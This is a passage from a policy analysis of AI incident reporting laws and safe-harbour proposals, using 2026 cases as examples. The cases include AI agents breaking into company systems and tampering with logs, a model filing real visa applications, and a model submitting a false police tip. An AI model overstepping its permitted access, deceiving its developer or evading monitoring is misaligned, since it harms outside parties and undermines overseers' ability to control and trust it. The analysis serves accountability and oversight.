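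Anthropic's October disclosures concerned models that filled in forms on live government websites. In one test, a model had to complete a practice copy of a US visa application. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. It filed one application in May and 19 in August, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026). The department hadn't processed any of them when Anthropic discovered the problem.

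In another case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On July 18 it reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders and submitted a tip falsely claiming to remember seeing someone who matched a description. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that the tip went to spam and never reached homicide investigators. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts or enter personal data, but had not forbidden it to submit forms.

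The police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them on October 7. Two days later, when Anthropic published its report, they called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Anthropic took 72 days to find the tip and another nine to tell the police, so most of the delay they criticized was in detection. To satisfy them, a company would have had to monitor its tests better as well as report more quickly.

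The White House responded on the same day. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the White House's new AI task force said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and move quickly to repair any harm. The task force later asked a senior defence official to design a process for reporting incidents. Anthropic had itself told the government about the visa applications, and within days every developer faced stricter expectations.

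### Google's silence

Google's Gemini models broke into three companies' systems during a test that an outside lab ran. Fischer and Presta report that Google waited nearly two months to tell the public, and did so only because *The Wall Street Journal* asked it for comment. The story came out in September, when OpenAI and Anthropic had already been answering questions for weeks.

### OpenAI's promise to disclose faster

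In mid-September, OpenAI disclosed six more incidents and pledged to disclose future ones within six to twelve days, according to The Business Index's *OpenAI Gives Itself Six Days to Confess AI Safety Failures* (2026). OpenAI was the first AI developer to set itself such a deadline.

The effect of such a deadline depends on when it starts to run. If it ran from the day a developer found an incident, OpenAI would have met it for the Hugging Face incident but not for the Medicare one, where at least 29 days passed between its internal record and its email. Anthropic would have met a 12-day limit for the police tip, because it told the public 11 days after the discovery, but the Philadelphia police were still angry. A deadline that runs from discovery also gives a developer no reason to search its records sooner.

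On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies signed a White House accord that commits them to several layers of controls and audits. President Trump called it "morally binding", which suggests that breaking it carries no legal penalty.

### Where the European investigations stand

The European Commission, which enforces the EU's AI Act, also sought information from AI developers. Its AI Office sent formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after judging the documents they had provided voluntarily to be insufficient, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, confirmed in October that requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models, but did not name them. She said the requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

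Accounts differ on whether the Commission has opened an investigation. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported in October that the EU was already investigating both companies, and Fischer and Presta wrote in late November that the AI Office had opened an investigation into the Hugging Face incident. In its latest statement, quoted in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), the Commission said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Formal proceedings could begin in December or slip to January, according to Bloomberg's sources, and could lead to fines of up to 3% of a company's yearly sales.

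### Did candour bring the scrutiny?

In July 2026, Arnold and Llerena predicted in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that as long as reporting stayed almost entirely voluntary, companies that offered information would face more scrutiny than less cooperative ones.

The lawsuit against OpenAI is the best evidence that a developer's disclosures can be used against it. ABC News' *AI safety group sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports the plaintiffs' allegation that roughly 700 agents took part in the breach. The same figure appears in METR's investigation, which OpenAI had allowed. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports their argument that OpenAI knew its agents were out of control before the breach. OpenAI had published the warning signs itself a month earlier. Hoefer notes more generally that a candid report can help a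 plaintiff or prosecutor show what a company knew and when.

The EU's reported plans also seem to fit the prediction, since they concern OpenAI and Anthropic but not Google. But Google's incidents became public later and happened in an outside lab's test, so the Commission may have other reasons to treat Google differently. The Commission may also have sent Google one of its October requests.

The opposing view is that these companies were sued and criticized for what their models did, not for disclosing it. The lawsuit accuses OpenAI of breaking into computers, and *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) quotes the plaintiffs' slogan that OpenAI "is responsible for the conduct of its agents". The attorneys general objected to OpenAI's testing. Albanese and the Philadelphia police complained that disclosure came too late, and Casar complained that Anthropic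 had disclosed too little, but none of them suggested that the companies should have kept quiet.

The critics did object to the conduct and the delays, as this reply says, but a developer deciding whether to report wants to know whether it would have been criticized if it had said nothing. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI probably would have been, because the victim had gone to the police and investigators might have traced the attack. But Services Australia had failed to notice the Medicare breach for almost three months, and the false tip was sitting in a spam folder. Albanese and the Philadelphia police would probably never have complained if the companies had kept those incidents to themselves.

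The prediction is plausible for incidents without an outside witness, which include most misalignment findings. It remains unproven because we can't compare these developers with ones that had similar incidents and stayed silent, since we don't know who those are. According to The Decoder, METR had documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies by July, so the well-known cases are a small and unusual selection. Among the well-known cases, Google comes closest to a developer that stayed silent, but it is only one company, and a newspaper found out about its incident.

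The inequality in the first section depends partly on the collateral consequences of reporting, which in the 2026 cases included a lawsuit, a state investigation and a public rebuke from a prime minister. It also depends on the chance that a silent developer gets caught and on how much worse its treatment would then be. The 2026 cases provide very little evidence about either, so we can't say whether OpenAI and Anthropic would have done better to keep quiet.

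The cases also aren't independent. OpenAI's disclosure led directly to Anthropic's review, and Casar used OpenAI's report to demand more from Anthropic. Five companies facing five different governments would have been much better evidence of how authorities usually respond. But the link between the two companies shows that one company's disclosure can help another find its own incidents, since Anthropic had overlooked its April incident for three months and found it within a week of starting to look.

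## AI reporting laws and proposals for protected reporting

In most of the 2026 cases it was unclear whether the law required the developer to report anything. California has had a reporting law since January 2026, laws in New York and Illinois take effect on January 1, 2027, and the EU's AI Act has its own reporting duty. Authorities can penalise a developer that fails to report, but the reporting rules don't promise lighter treatment to one that comes forward.

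### What the state laws require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, requires frontier developers to report any "critical safety incident" to the state. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which contains the final version of the state's RAISE Act, uses the same definition. So does the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315. An event qualifies if it fits one of these descriptions:

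- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury.
- A model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring", and does so "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". It must also demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk".

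A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will help cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model would have to give expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, evade its developer's or user's control, or commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
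|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The emergency management agency and the Attorney General |
| Normal deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| When the clock starts | On discovering the incident | On determining that one occurred, or on learning enough to reasonably believe it | On learning enough to reasonably believe that one occurred |
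| Open to public-records requests | No | No | No |

Suppose a developer's monitoring produces enough evidence on March 1 for a reasonable belief that a reportable incident has occurred, and staff confirm it on March 20. The New York and Illinois deadlines would be March 4. In California, the developer could argue that it discovered the incident on March 20, which would make the deadline April 4. In all three states, the developer has 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

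The report only has to give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies and "a short and plain statement" of what happened. Arnold and Llerena argue that this is too little to learn from. After the Hugging Face breach, for example, officials would have needed to know how hard the test environment was to escape, what instructions the agents had, and whether OpenAI had seen similar behaviour before.

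### Why most misalignment findings are not reportable

Three of the four descriptions require actual harm, so a misalignment finding can normally qualify only under the one about deception. But an alignment audit often consists of evaluations designed to elicit deception. If a model lies to its developer in such an evaluation, the developer doesn't have to report it as an incident.

This exclusion makes sense because developers might otherwise have to report their most successful tests, which would encourage them to run easier ones. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) warned that a legal duty to disclose test results might deter some developers from testing rigorously.

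The exclusion matters less for behaviour that a developer notices in ordinary use, which is how Anthropic found the most concerning behaviours of Claude Mythos Preview. A model that hid its actions from its developer's monitoring during routine work could meet the first two parts of the deception test. The developer would still have to decide whether the behaviour showed materially increased catastrophic risk, and could easily decide that it did not if the concealment was rare and harmed nobody. Arnold and Llerena object that the laws require this judgment before a report is made, when the report is supposed to produce the information needed to make it.

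Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, every three months or on another agreed schedule. Their published safety frameworks must cover the risk that a model gets around oversight. If a developer assesses that risk and finds evidence of deception, the summary should reflect it, even if the evidence came from a test designed to elicit deception.

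This route has two weaknesses. Arnold and Llerena point out that a company has a reason to assess less when its reporting duty depends on its own risk assessments and the law sets no minimum standard for them. The same incentive discourages environmental audits. The summaries may also stay with the agency that receives them. California and Illinois authorise officials to share incident reports with other parts of government, but those provisions don't mention the summaries. New York's provision covers both.

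### Why the Hugging Face breach did not qualify

Jonathan Snow, a senior official in California's emergency services office, told a legislative hearing on August 10, 2026 that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. The office later told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that SB 53 was "not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

The breach had caused no known deaths or injuries and far less than $1 billion of damage, so only the deception test remained. Arnold and Llerena had analyzed that test in July. They thought OpenAI's agents might have deceived the company by bypassing its restrictions to complete its evaluation with stolen answers. But the agents might also have just used every available means to finish the task. The exclusion for evaluations arguably did not apply, because this one measured hacking ability and was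 not meant to provoke an attack on a real company. Arnold and Llerena considered the increase in catastrophic risk the hardest part to establish, because an intrusion with limited financial harm is far less severe than mass casualties.

The case for treating the breach as reportable became stronger after Snow spoke. On August 26, outside investigators reported that agents had tampered with logs, which looks much more like subverting a developer's monitoring, though Snow may still have been right about catastrophic risk. A developer that initially decides an incident isn't reportable may need to revisit that decision as it learns more.

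*Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), the California Assembly's background paper for the hearing, summarised reportable incidents as those causing death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage. It left out deception, the only kind of incident in the definition that doesn't require harm.

The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that in late August, in the last days of the legislative session, OpenAI asked the state to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor these models for conduct that could defeat another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. The change would probably cover another Hugging Face breach, but not a model that deceives only its own developer.

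### Hidden from the public but not from prosecutors

A journalist can't use public-records laws to obtain an incident report in any of the three states. The states will instead publish anonymised summaries, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. Texas's attorney general, by contrast, ordered the release of the reports that Samsung had given the state environmental commission.

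The confidentiality doesn't keep reports from law enforcement. In Illinois the developer reports directly to the Attorney General, who enforces the law. California's emergency services office may send a report to other state agencies, and New York's office must consider sending it to the state attorney general. California's SB 53 doesn't stop officials from using a report in an investigation, and neither do the reporting provisions in the other two states. A plaintiff can also demand the report in a lawsuit, because an exemption from public-records requests doesn't create an audit privilege.

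The penalties for silence are small compared with these risks. Under SB 53, California can seek up to $1 million per violation, but only from developers with revenue above $500 million. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report, but the law sets no penalty if they don't. Illinois can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). If a developer expects a 5% chance of getting caught, a $1 million penalty adds only $50,000 to the expected cost of silence, while a single lawsuit could cost far more. Private plaintiffs can't sue over a breach of New York's RAISE Act itself, as IRMI notes, but they can still sue under other laws.

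The California law may do more to raise the chance of detection by protecting whistleblowers. If employees responsible for handling safety incidents have reasonable cause to believe that a catastrophic risk poses a specific and substantial danger, or that the developer has violated the law, the developer can't punish them for telling the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates on the investigation to the person who made the report. These provisions don't cover an employee who tells a journalist, or one whose only evidence is that a model lies in tests, unless the lying suggests a catastrophic danger.

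### The European duty and the research exemption

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act applies to providers of the most capable general-purpose models. They must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office, and to national authorities where appropriate, "without undue delay". An incident is serious if it leads directly or indirectly to any of the following:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
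- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The European definition covers more kinds of harm than the American state laws do. Under those laws, a single death or injury normally counts only if it results from a loss of control or from unauthorised access to a model's weights. The European definition doesn't limit the cause or set a dollar threshold for property damage. But it has no equivalent of the state laws' deception category, so a misalignment finding without outside consequences isn't a serious incident. The AI Office can still learn of such findings by requesting a provider's documents.

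A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, adds specific deadlines. A company has two days to report a serious disruption of infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. The cybersecurity category includes cyberattacks that involve the model, so it fits the 2026 break-ins much better than the American definition does. OpenAI notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face breach, according to GovAI's September 2026 policy brief *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*.

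The Commission's template for these reports states that filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing. This should make it harder for a plaintiff to present the filing as a confession, but it doesn't stop anyone from using the facts in it. The Act requires officials to protect trade secrets and other confidential information, but it gives no immunity. The Commission must consider a company's commitments under the code when it sets a fine, which is a weak form of penalty mitigation and doesn't specifically reward disclosure.

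The Act also may not cover the tests that went wrong in 2026. It exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before the model goes on the market or into service. Some lawyers argue that this exempts developers' internal tests. OpenAI's main model in the Hugging Face breach was an internal prototype that it never meant to release, which supports their argument.

The exemption is a poor fit for one of the models in the breach, GPT-5.6 Sol, because it was already available to the public. The Act also excludes "testing in real world conditions" from the exemption, and the agents acted on real companies' systems. That exclusion may not apply, however, because the Act defines such testing as a trial outside a simulated environment to gather data, and OpenAI meant to keep its agents inside one. The Commission's requests for information suggest that it thinks the Act may apply.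 If the Act does not apply, European law would require no report when an unreleased model causes harm during an internal test, and several of the 2026 incidents began in internal tests.

### Federal guidance and the White House process

The United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI. In October 2026 three federal agencies issued voluntary guidance on AI incidents: the National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The guidance has categories for both incidents and near misses, whereas the state laws have no general category for near misses.

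The guidance could still have legal effects through the states. All three laws let officials designate a federal guidance document as an alternative to the state's own reporting rules if its standards are at least roughly as strict. A developer that chooses the federal document but fails to follow it breaks state law. Illinois also requires the federal alternative to include independent audits.

Immunity from state penalties or private lawsuits would require an Act of Congress, so neither the guidance nor the reporting process that the White House task force is planning can provide it. Without new legislation, confidentiality would depend on existing exemptions in the federal Freedom of Information Act, such as the one for confidential business information. Such an exemption keeps a report from the public but doesn't stop one agency from giving it to another.

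### Proposals to shield companies from liability

Kolt and colleagues proposed a much broader exchange of information than these laws require. Developers would report near misses and the results of safety tests, including evidence that a model can deceive or seek power. Many misalignment findings would therefore be reportable even if no harm had occurred.

Governments, other developers and independent experts would all receive information on risks, incidents and safeguards, but only governments would learn how developers train their models and what they plan to use them for. A developer would get other companies' reports only if it contributed its own. This would give companies a reason to take part besides penalties, and stop them from benefiting from others' reports without disclosing anything themselves.

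In a voluntary scheme, the main protection would be de-identification. Governments would see which company had filed a report, but other developers and experts would not. Kolt and colleagues concede that readers might guess the company from the tests described in the report. They also suggest that developers pay a deposit before joining and get it back in stages if they take part in good faith.

If governments made reporting part of a regulatory regime, Kolt and colleagues would add liability safe harbours modelled on those in environmental and financial regulation. These would protect a company from "legal liability arising from participation in the reporting framework". Regulators could still punish negligent or deliberate misreporting, and approved auditors could help detect it.

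Companies could escape responsibility for harm by disclosing it, depending on what counts as liability arising from participation. If the phrase covers only the extra legal risk created by the report, a company like Hugging Face could still sue over a break-in but could not use the report as evidence. If it covers the conduct that the report describes, the victim might lose its claim altogether. The narrower reading preserves the victim's claim, but it does less to reassure a developer whose report would show a plaintiff where to look for other evidence.

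Environmental safe harbours range from the EPA's discretionary penalty reductions to complete immunity, which Guerrero and Innes associated with higher emissions, so copying environmental regulation doesn't settle how much protection to give AI developers. Kolt worked on the paper at Google DeepMind, which such a safe harbour would protect, though most of the other authors came from universities and research institutes.

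GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, recommends in a brief that policymakers pilot safe harbours to encourage candid, early reporting. Reports would go to the authorities that run the existing state and EU systems. GovAI also recommends extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use.

The safe harbour is one of the brief's seven recommendations, and several others would limit what a developer gains from it. Sufficiently serious incidents and near misses would require an independent investigation, so a company could not close the matter by filing a report. Developers would also have to preserve specified data and make plans to fix the failure. Someone would check that they carried out those plans, which is the step where the FAA's disclosure programme was weakest.

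A safe harbour could reward companies for reporting sooner and in more detail than the law requires. A legal duty alone may produce only the short statement that current laws require, several days after the event. Critics could object to protecting a report that the law already requires, and the EPA refuses its discount for violations found through mandatory monitoring for much the same reason. A pilot would show whether companies reported sooner and in more detail, and the government could end it if they used the protection mainly to avoid lawsuits.

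Arnold and Llerena suggest a way to make reporting less burdensome. Companies could combine some of their findings in periodic, anonymised reports, so the government would learn about problems without punishing anyone for looking for them. For urgent incidents, a developer could send a simple notice first and a full account after dealing with the problem. These measures would give less legal protection than a safe harbour but would be easier to introduce. Anonymising would work better for common behaviours than for a striking event at one of a handful of companies.

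### Proposals for a recipient that cannot punish

The other approach is to change who receives the report. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) compares nine industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. Wei and Heim found that systems meant to help people learn from mistakes rarely also hold companies responsible, because the two aims call for opposite designs. They suggest that governments may need a separate system for each.

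Mandatory reports of serious harm usually go to regulators. For near misses, Wei and Heim favour reporting without punishment. They regard NASA's system as the gold standard of voluntary reporting to a body that doesn't regulate the people reporting. Possible protections include anonymity and limits on the use of reports in court. In one survey they cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the law protected the reports from discovery in lawsuits. Serious harm would remain outside the voluntary system, as accidents do in NASA's.

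Near misses are valuable partly because they are so common. One hospital study cited by Wei and Heim found that 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and less than 1% caused major harm. Nobody knows whether AI failures follow a similar pattern, but if they do, a reporting law limited to catastrophic harm will not cover most incidents.

Wei and Heim also show how companies exploit loopholes in mandatory reporting. Some state laws exempted data breaches from notification if the stolen data was encrypted, and companies then did not report breaches even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key. States that closed the loophole had 13.1% fewer consumer complaints about data breaches. AI developers have at least as much room to interpret the phrase "materially increased catastrophic risk."

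The main objection to copying NASA's system is that a similar programme failed in the railroad industry. The Federal Railroad Administration set it up, and NASA ran it, but only 23 of about 800 American railroads joined, and some later withdrew because they thought it was ineffective. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be more willing to join, because they compete intensely and share little technical information. Labour unions also helped run some of the FAA's other reporting programmes, and the AI industry has almost none.

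One way to encourage participation is to involve companies and employees early, as the FAA did when it designed the aviation system. Wide coverage should also be easier to reach because there are few frontier developers. A railroad programme with 23 members covers only 3% of railroad companies, whereas five or six members could cover most of frontier AI. However, reports from so few companies would still be hard to de-identify.

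Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, proposed a similar voluntary national hub. In *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database*, Robusto (2025) proposes housing it at NIST, which sets technical standards but has no power to regulate companies. Developers, whistleblowers, researchers and people harmed by AI could report. The hub would exclude very little, accepting reports of both actual harms and hazards that "could plausibly lead to an AI incident". A misalignment finding could qualify as a hazard.

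Congress would guarantee by law that the reports stay confidential. People could reveal their identity to the hub's staff and remain anonymous to everyone else, and employees would be protected from retaliation. The proposal doesn't give companies immunity, though, so a developer that reported a finding could still be sued if the information came out another way.

This is probably the strongest objection to the hub, because NASA's system offers pilots a waiver of sanctions as well as confidentiality. Robusto's answer is to make reporting easy and safe, with a form that has few compulsory questions and a host that companies already trust. At the time of the memo, nearly 300 organisations belonged to NIST's AI safety consortium. Employees and outside researchers could also report on a developer, so the hub would not depend entirely on companies. However, its breadth could be a problem, since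 the same staff would handle both complaints about biased tenant screening and warnings about chemical weapons.

The Linux Foundation's Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) is further along but offers less protection. TinyFish's *What the evidence list actually defines* compares it with NASA's system. Reports to SAFE go to the alliance that runs it, not to an independent third party. Its design principles include de-identification, but SAFE had not yet implemented this when TinyFish made the comparison. SAFE also has no formal safe harbour, and therefore no exclusions from one.

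TinyFish questions whether anyone has a reason to report under those conditions. SAFE's supporters could reply that SAFE cannot fine anyone and that a developer may want warnings from its competitors. Developers would have more reason to report if SAFE adopted Kolt and colleagues' rule that only contributors receive reports, but the rule would not protect a company from a court order to hand over what it had submitted.

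### Bills in Congress

Congress has considered several bills on AI incidents, and the best-known ones focus on collecting reports. Robusto describes two from 2024. The Secure AI Act would have created a public database of safety and security incidents. The AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act, which a House committee approved that September, would have required only a report on how to set up a database. Neither became law before that Congress ended in January 2025.

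The more recent FRONTIER Act goes further. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum post about the bill, lists its main parts as transparency requirements, independent audits, incident reporting, an emergency authority and limits on some state laws. The list includes no immunity or reduced penalties for companies that disclose their own failures.

In the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, Congress created protections for companies that share technical details of cyber threats with the government. The California Legislature's *AB979* lists them: sharing doesn't waive legal privilege, the information is exempt from freedom-of-information requests, and regulators can't use it in enforcement. These are close to the protections in the AI proposals. But Congress gave the law an expiry date, so the protections lapse unless legislators keep renewing it.

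It would also cover only some of what AI developers find. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI could have shared details of the software flaw its agents exploited as information about a cyber threat. A transcript of a model lying to its developer about its work would usually contain no such information.

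## How the precedents compare and what fits misalignment findings

The four older bargains differ in whom they protect and what the authority gives up. State audit laws vary, so the table uses Texas's, which offers both privilege and immunity.

| | EPA Audit Policy | Texas audit act | NASA's reporting system | FAA company programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets protection | Companies, not their staff | Companies | Individuals such as pilots and mechanics | Airlines, repair stations, flight schools |
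| Who receives the report | The EPA | The state regulator | NASA, which can't punish anyone | The FAA |
| What the authority waives | All or three-quarters of the gravity-based penalty | Civil and administrative penalties, plus use of the audit report as evidence | Fines and licence suspensions, but not the finding of a violation | Civil penalties |
| What it excludes | Serious harm or danger, repeat violations, breaches of settlements | Deliberate or reckless violations, injuries, repeat patterns, large competitive gains | Deliberate violations, crimes, accidents, anyone with a violation in the past five years | Reckless or intentional violations, doubts about fitness to operate |
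| What the public can read | Settlements, minus confidential business information | Usually not the audit report | De-identified accounts | Normally nothing |
| Who checks the fix | Mostly the company, which certifies it | The state regulator, if the company discloses | Nobody, since NASA can't require a fix | The airline, then an FAA inspector and manager |

The EPA is the most open of the three authorities that deal with companies. It publishes the agreements it reaches under the policy, including the violation and the schedule for returning to compliance.

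None of the four precedents sends reports to a body that can order a repair but can't punish whoever reports. Pilots trust NASA, but NASA had no power to move a helicopter route. The EPA and the FAA can require a fix, but a company that reports to them is admitting its violations to a regulator that can punish it. An AI scheme would need some protection from punishment and some power to require repairs, because a developer has to feel safe enough to describe a deceptive model and someone has to make sure the problem is dealt with.

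### Two 2026 disclosures under the EPA's conditions

The break-in at Hugging Face and the false tip to the Philadelphia police are easier cases than a finding that never left the developer's computers, because both were incidents. Suppose a regulator had forbidden developers to let their models act on outside systems without permission, and had offered the EPA's penalty reduction on the same conditions.

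| Condition | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Anthropic and the police tip |
|---|---|---|
| Systematic discovery | Arguable | Met |
| Voluntary discovery | Probably met | Probably met |
| Disclosure within 21 days | Met for the break-in, missed for earlier escapes | Met |
| Independent discovery | Failed | Met |
| Correction within 60 days | Partly met | Partly met |
| Steps against recurrence | Met on paper | Met on paper |
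| No repeat violations | Met | Met |
| No serious harm or danger | Uncertain | Met |
| Cooperation | Probably met | Probably met |

OpenAI would lose its discount because Hugging Face reported the break-in first. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) shows that by July 16 the company had stopped the intrusion and reported it to law enforcement. OpenAI connected the break-in to its own models four days later. It could argue that nobody had complained about OpenAI, since Hugging Face still didn't know which model had attacked it. The EPA can also excuse a firm that was unaware of an investigation, but only a civil one, and Hugging Face had gone to the police. The condition is also meant to reserve the discount for information that the authorities would otherwise lack, and here they already knew about the break-in.

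Whether OpenAI would have met the EPA's 21-day deadline depends on what it had to disclose. It made the break-in public a day after tracing it. But the 21 days start when any employee has good reason to think that a violation may have occurred, and in late May an OpenAI team had seen agents reach the internet without permission. If that was itself a violation, the deadline passed by June 21 at the latest, a month before OpenAI disclosed anything. The deadline would be the same even though the leaders who handled the July outage hadn't heard about the May incident.

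Whether the discovery was systematic is arguable for a similar reason. A security alert led OpenAI to the problem, which is how a compliance system should work. But OpenAI admits that the monitors it uses to read models' reasoning were not running on these evaluations.

Anthropic does much better. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that neither the police nor Anthropic knew about the July 18 tip until the company found it in its own test logs on September 28. Anthropic told the police nine days later. The only threat to its timing is that the EPA's clock also starts when an "agent" of the firm has the relevant information. The EPA surely meant a human or a contractor. If an AI agent counted, the clock would have started when the model submitted the tip, and Anthropic's deadline would have been August 8.

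Both companies were quicker to restrict their models than to fix them. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the main model involved in the break-in. Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). These steps prevent a repeat for now, but they don't reduce a model's tendency to break into a server or invent a witness.

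The EPA's rule on repeat violations would be too lenient for misalignment findings. It counts an earlier violation only if the firm received formal notice of it or a reduced penalty for it. OpenAI's agents got onto the internet in May and again in July, but no regulator had cited the company for the May episode, so it wouldn't count. Anthropic's August visa applications are a harder case than the police tip, because by then the company had published three incidents of its models acting on real systems. Anthropic could reply that the causes were different. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* reports that all four of the break-ins Anthropic had found by September happened in tests built by the same outside partner. In the visa test, the model searched for the real form after a practice copy failed to load. A regulator would have to decide whether the break-ins and the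 visa applications are the same kind of violation.

So Anthropic, which took 72 days to notice its problem, could get the full waiver, while OpenAI, which went public a day after tracing its own, would get nothing. This difference follows from the logic of the bargain, even though it looks unfair. Only Anthropic told the authorities about something they would probably never have discovered.

If a regulator applied the independence condition to everything found after a first incident, a developer already under investigation could earn no credit for further discoveries and would have little reason to keep looking. OpenAI made such discoveries in the weeks after the break-in, when it found that its models had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services. It said it would notify the services' owners. The EPA can give credit for violations at a company's other plants,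 and an AI regulator should likewise be able to give credit for findings that involve other victims or other models.

### The same disclosures under NASA's ten-day rule

A pilot has ten days to file with NASA, starting from the violation or from the day when the pilot knew or should have known about it. OpenAI knew about the breach on July 20 and disclosed it on July 21. According to OpenAI's timeline, agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers on July 11. The company says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. If that means OpenAI should have known on July 11, a ten-day deadline would have ended on July 21, the day it disclosed.

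Anthropic's deadline would have been October 8, counting from its discovery. It told the police on October 7 and the public on October 9, so it would have met the deadline if telling the police was enough and missed it by a day if the rule required publication. If Anthropic should have known about the tip on the night its model sent it, the deadline would have been July 28.

This "should have known" standard suits AI developers better than a deadline that runs only from actual discovery. Developers keep their transcripts, so a regulator can ask how soon a competent company would have read them, and a developer can't gain extra time by searching slowly.

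Other parts of the aviation rules don't fit misalignment findings. NASA passes reports of crimes to the Justice Department with the reporter's name attached, so the Hugging Face case would probably not be protected however quickly OpenAI reported it. The FAA's waiver also requires that the violation was "inadvertent and not deliberate". One of OpenAI's agents reasoned that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized", and the attack went ahead, though the company hadn't intended it. A rule for AI would have to depend on the intentions of the developer's staff, because if the model's reasoning counted, the most serious findings would be the most likely to lose protection.

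### A finding may break no rule

A developer that catches its model lying in a test usually faces no fine that a regulator could waive, and its own safety policy may not require it to act either. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues explained in October 2025 that the misalignment commitments in Anthropic's policy applied only to models that passed a capability threshold the company had not yet reached.

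Publishing such a finding can still bring a developer bad press. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) ran a story about an Anthropic experiment in which Claude overruled a fictional version of the company's chief executive and kept raising the alarm about an unsafe model. Although the scenario was invented and nobody was harmed, the story raised doubts about the company's incentives and what its findings could prove. A developer that considers only fines and publicity will not disclose such a finding, because it has no fine to avoid and can expect some bad press.

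Lawmakers can create the missing penalty by requiring developers to report certain findings, which makes it a violation to hide a finding but not to have one. The regulator can then reduce the penalty for a developer that reports late but voluntarily. This seems sufficient in principle, but in practice someone has to define which findings count, and the phrase "materially increased catastrophic risk" in the state laws shows how much a poor definition leaves open to interpretation.

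NASA's experience suggests that people will also report hazards when they haven't broken a rule. But pilots know the system as one that protects them when they do break a rule, so it isn't clear that they would have started filing without that protection.

### There are few developers to hide among

NASA receives thousands of reports a month about similar flights, so a report with the names removed is hard to trace. If there were only six frontier developers, a reader could guess the source of an anonymous report one time in six by chance, and the details would usually identify it. For example, OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face incident describes the benchmark, the package server that the agents exploited and the messages they left there. Almost everyone in the industry would still recognize the company if its name were removed.

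De-identification can still help with common problems. Anthropic (2026) ran its misalignment simulations on models from six developers, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI. If several companies' models fail in the same way, the body receiving the reports could publish one merged account. If only one company has seen the behaviour, it could wait a few months and publish just the mechanism, for example that agents in separate tests had left notes for each other on a shared server. That would be enough for other developers to check their own servers.

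A better response is to depend less on anonymity. The FAA may not use a NASA report in an enforcement action, and this ban would protect a pilot even if others had guessed who wrote the report. An AI law could similarly forbid regulators to use a report against the company that filed it, but let them act on evidence from other sources. Customers and journalists could still draw their own conclusions from the report.

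The law could also protect individual employees, of whom there are thousands, but this works less well for a finding that only three people have read.

### Outsiders rarely see what a model does

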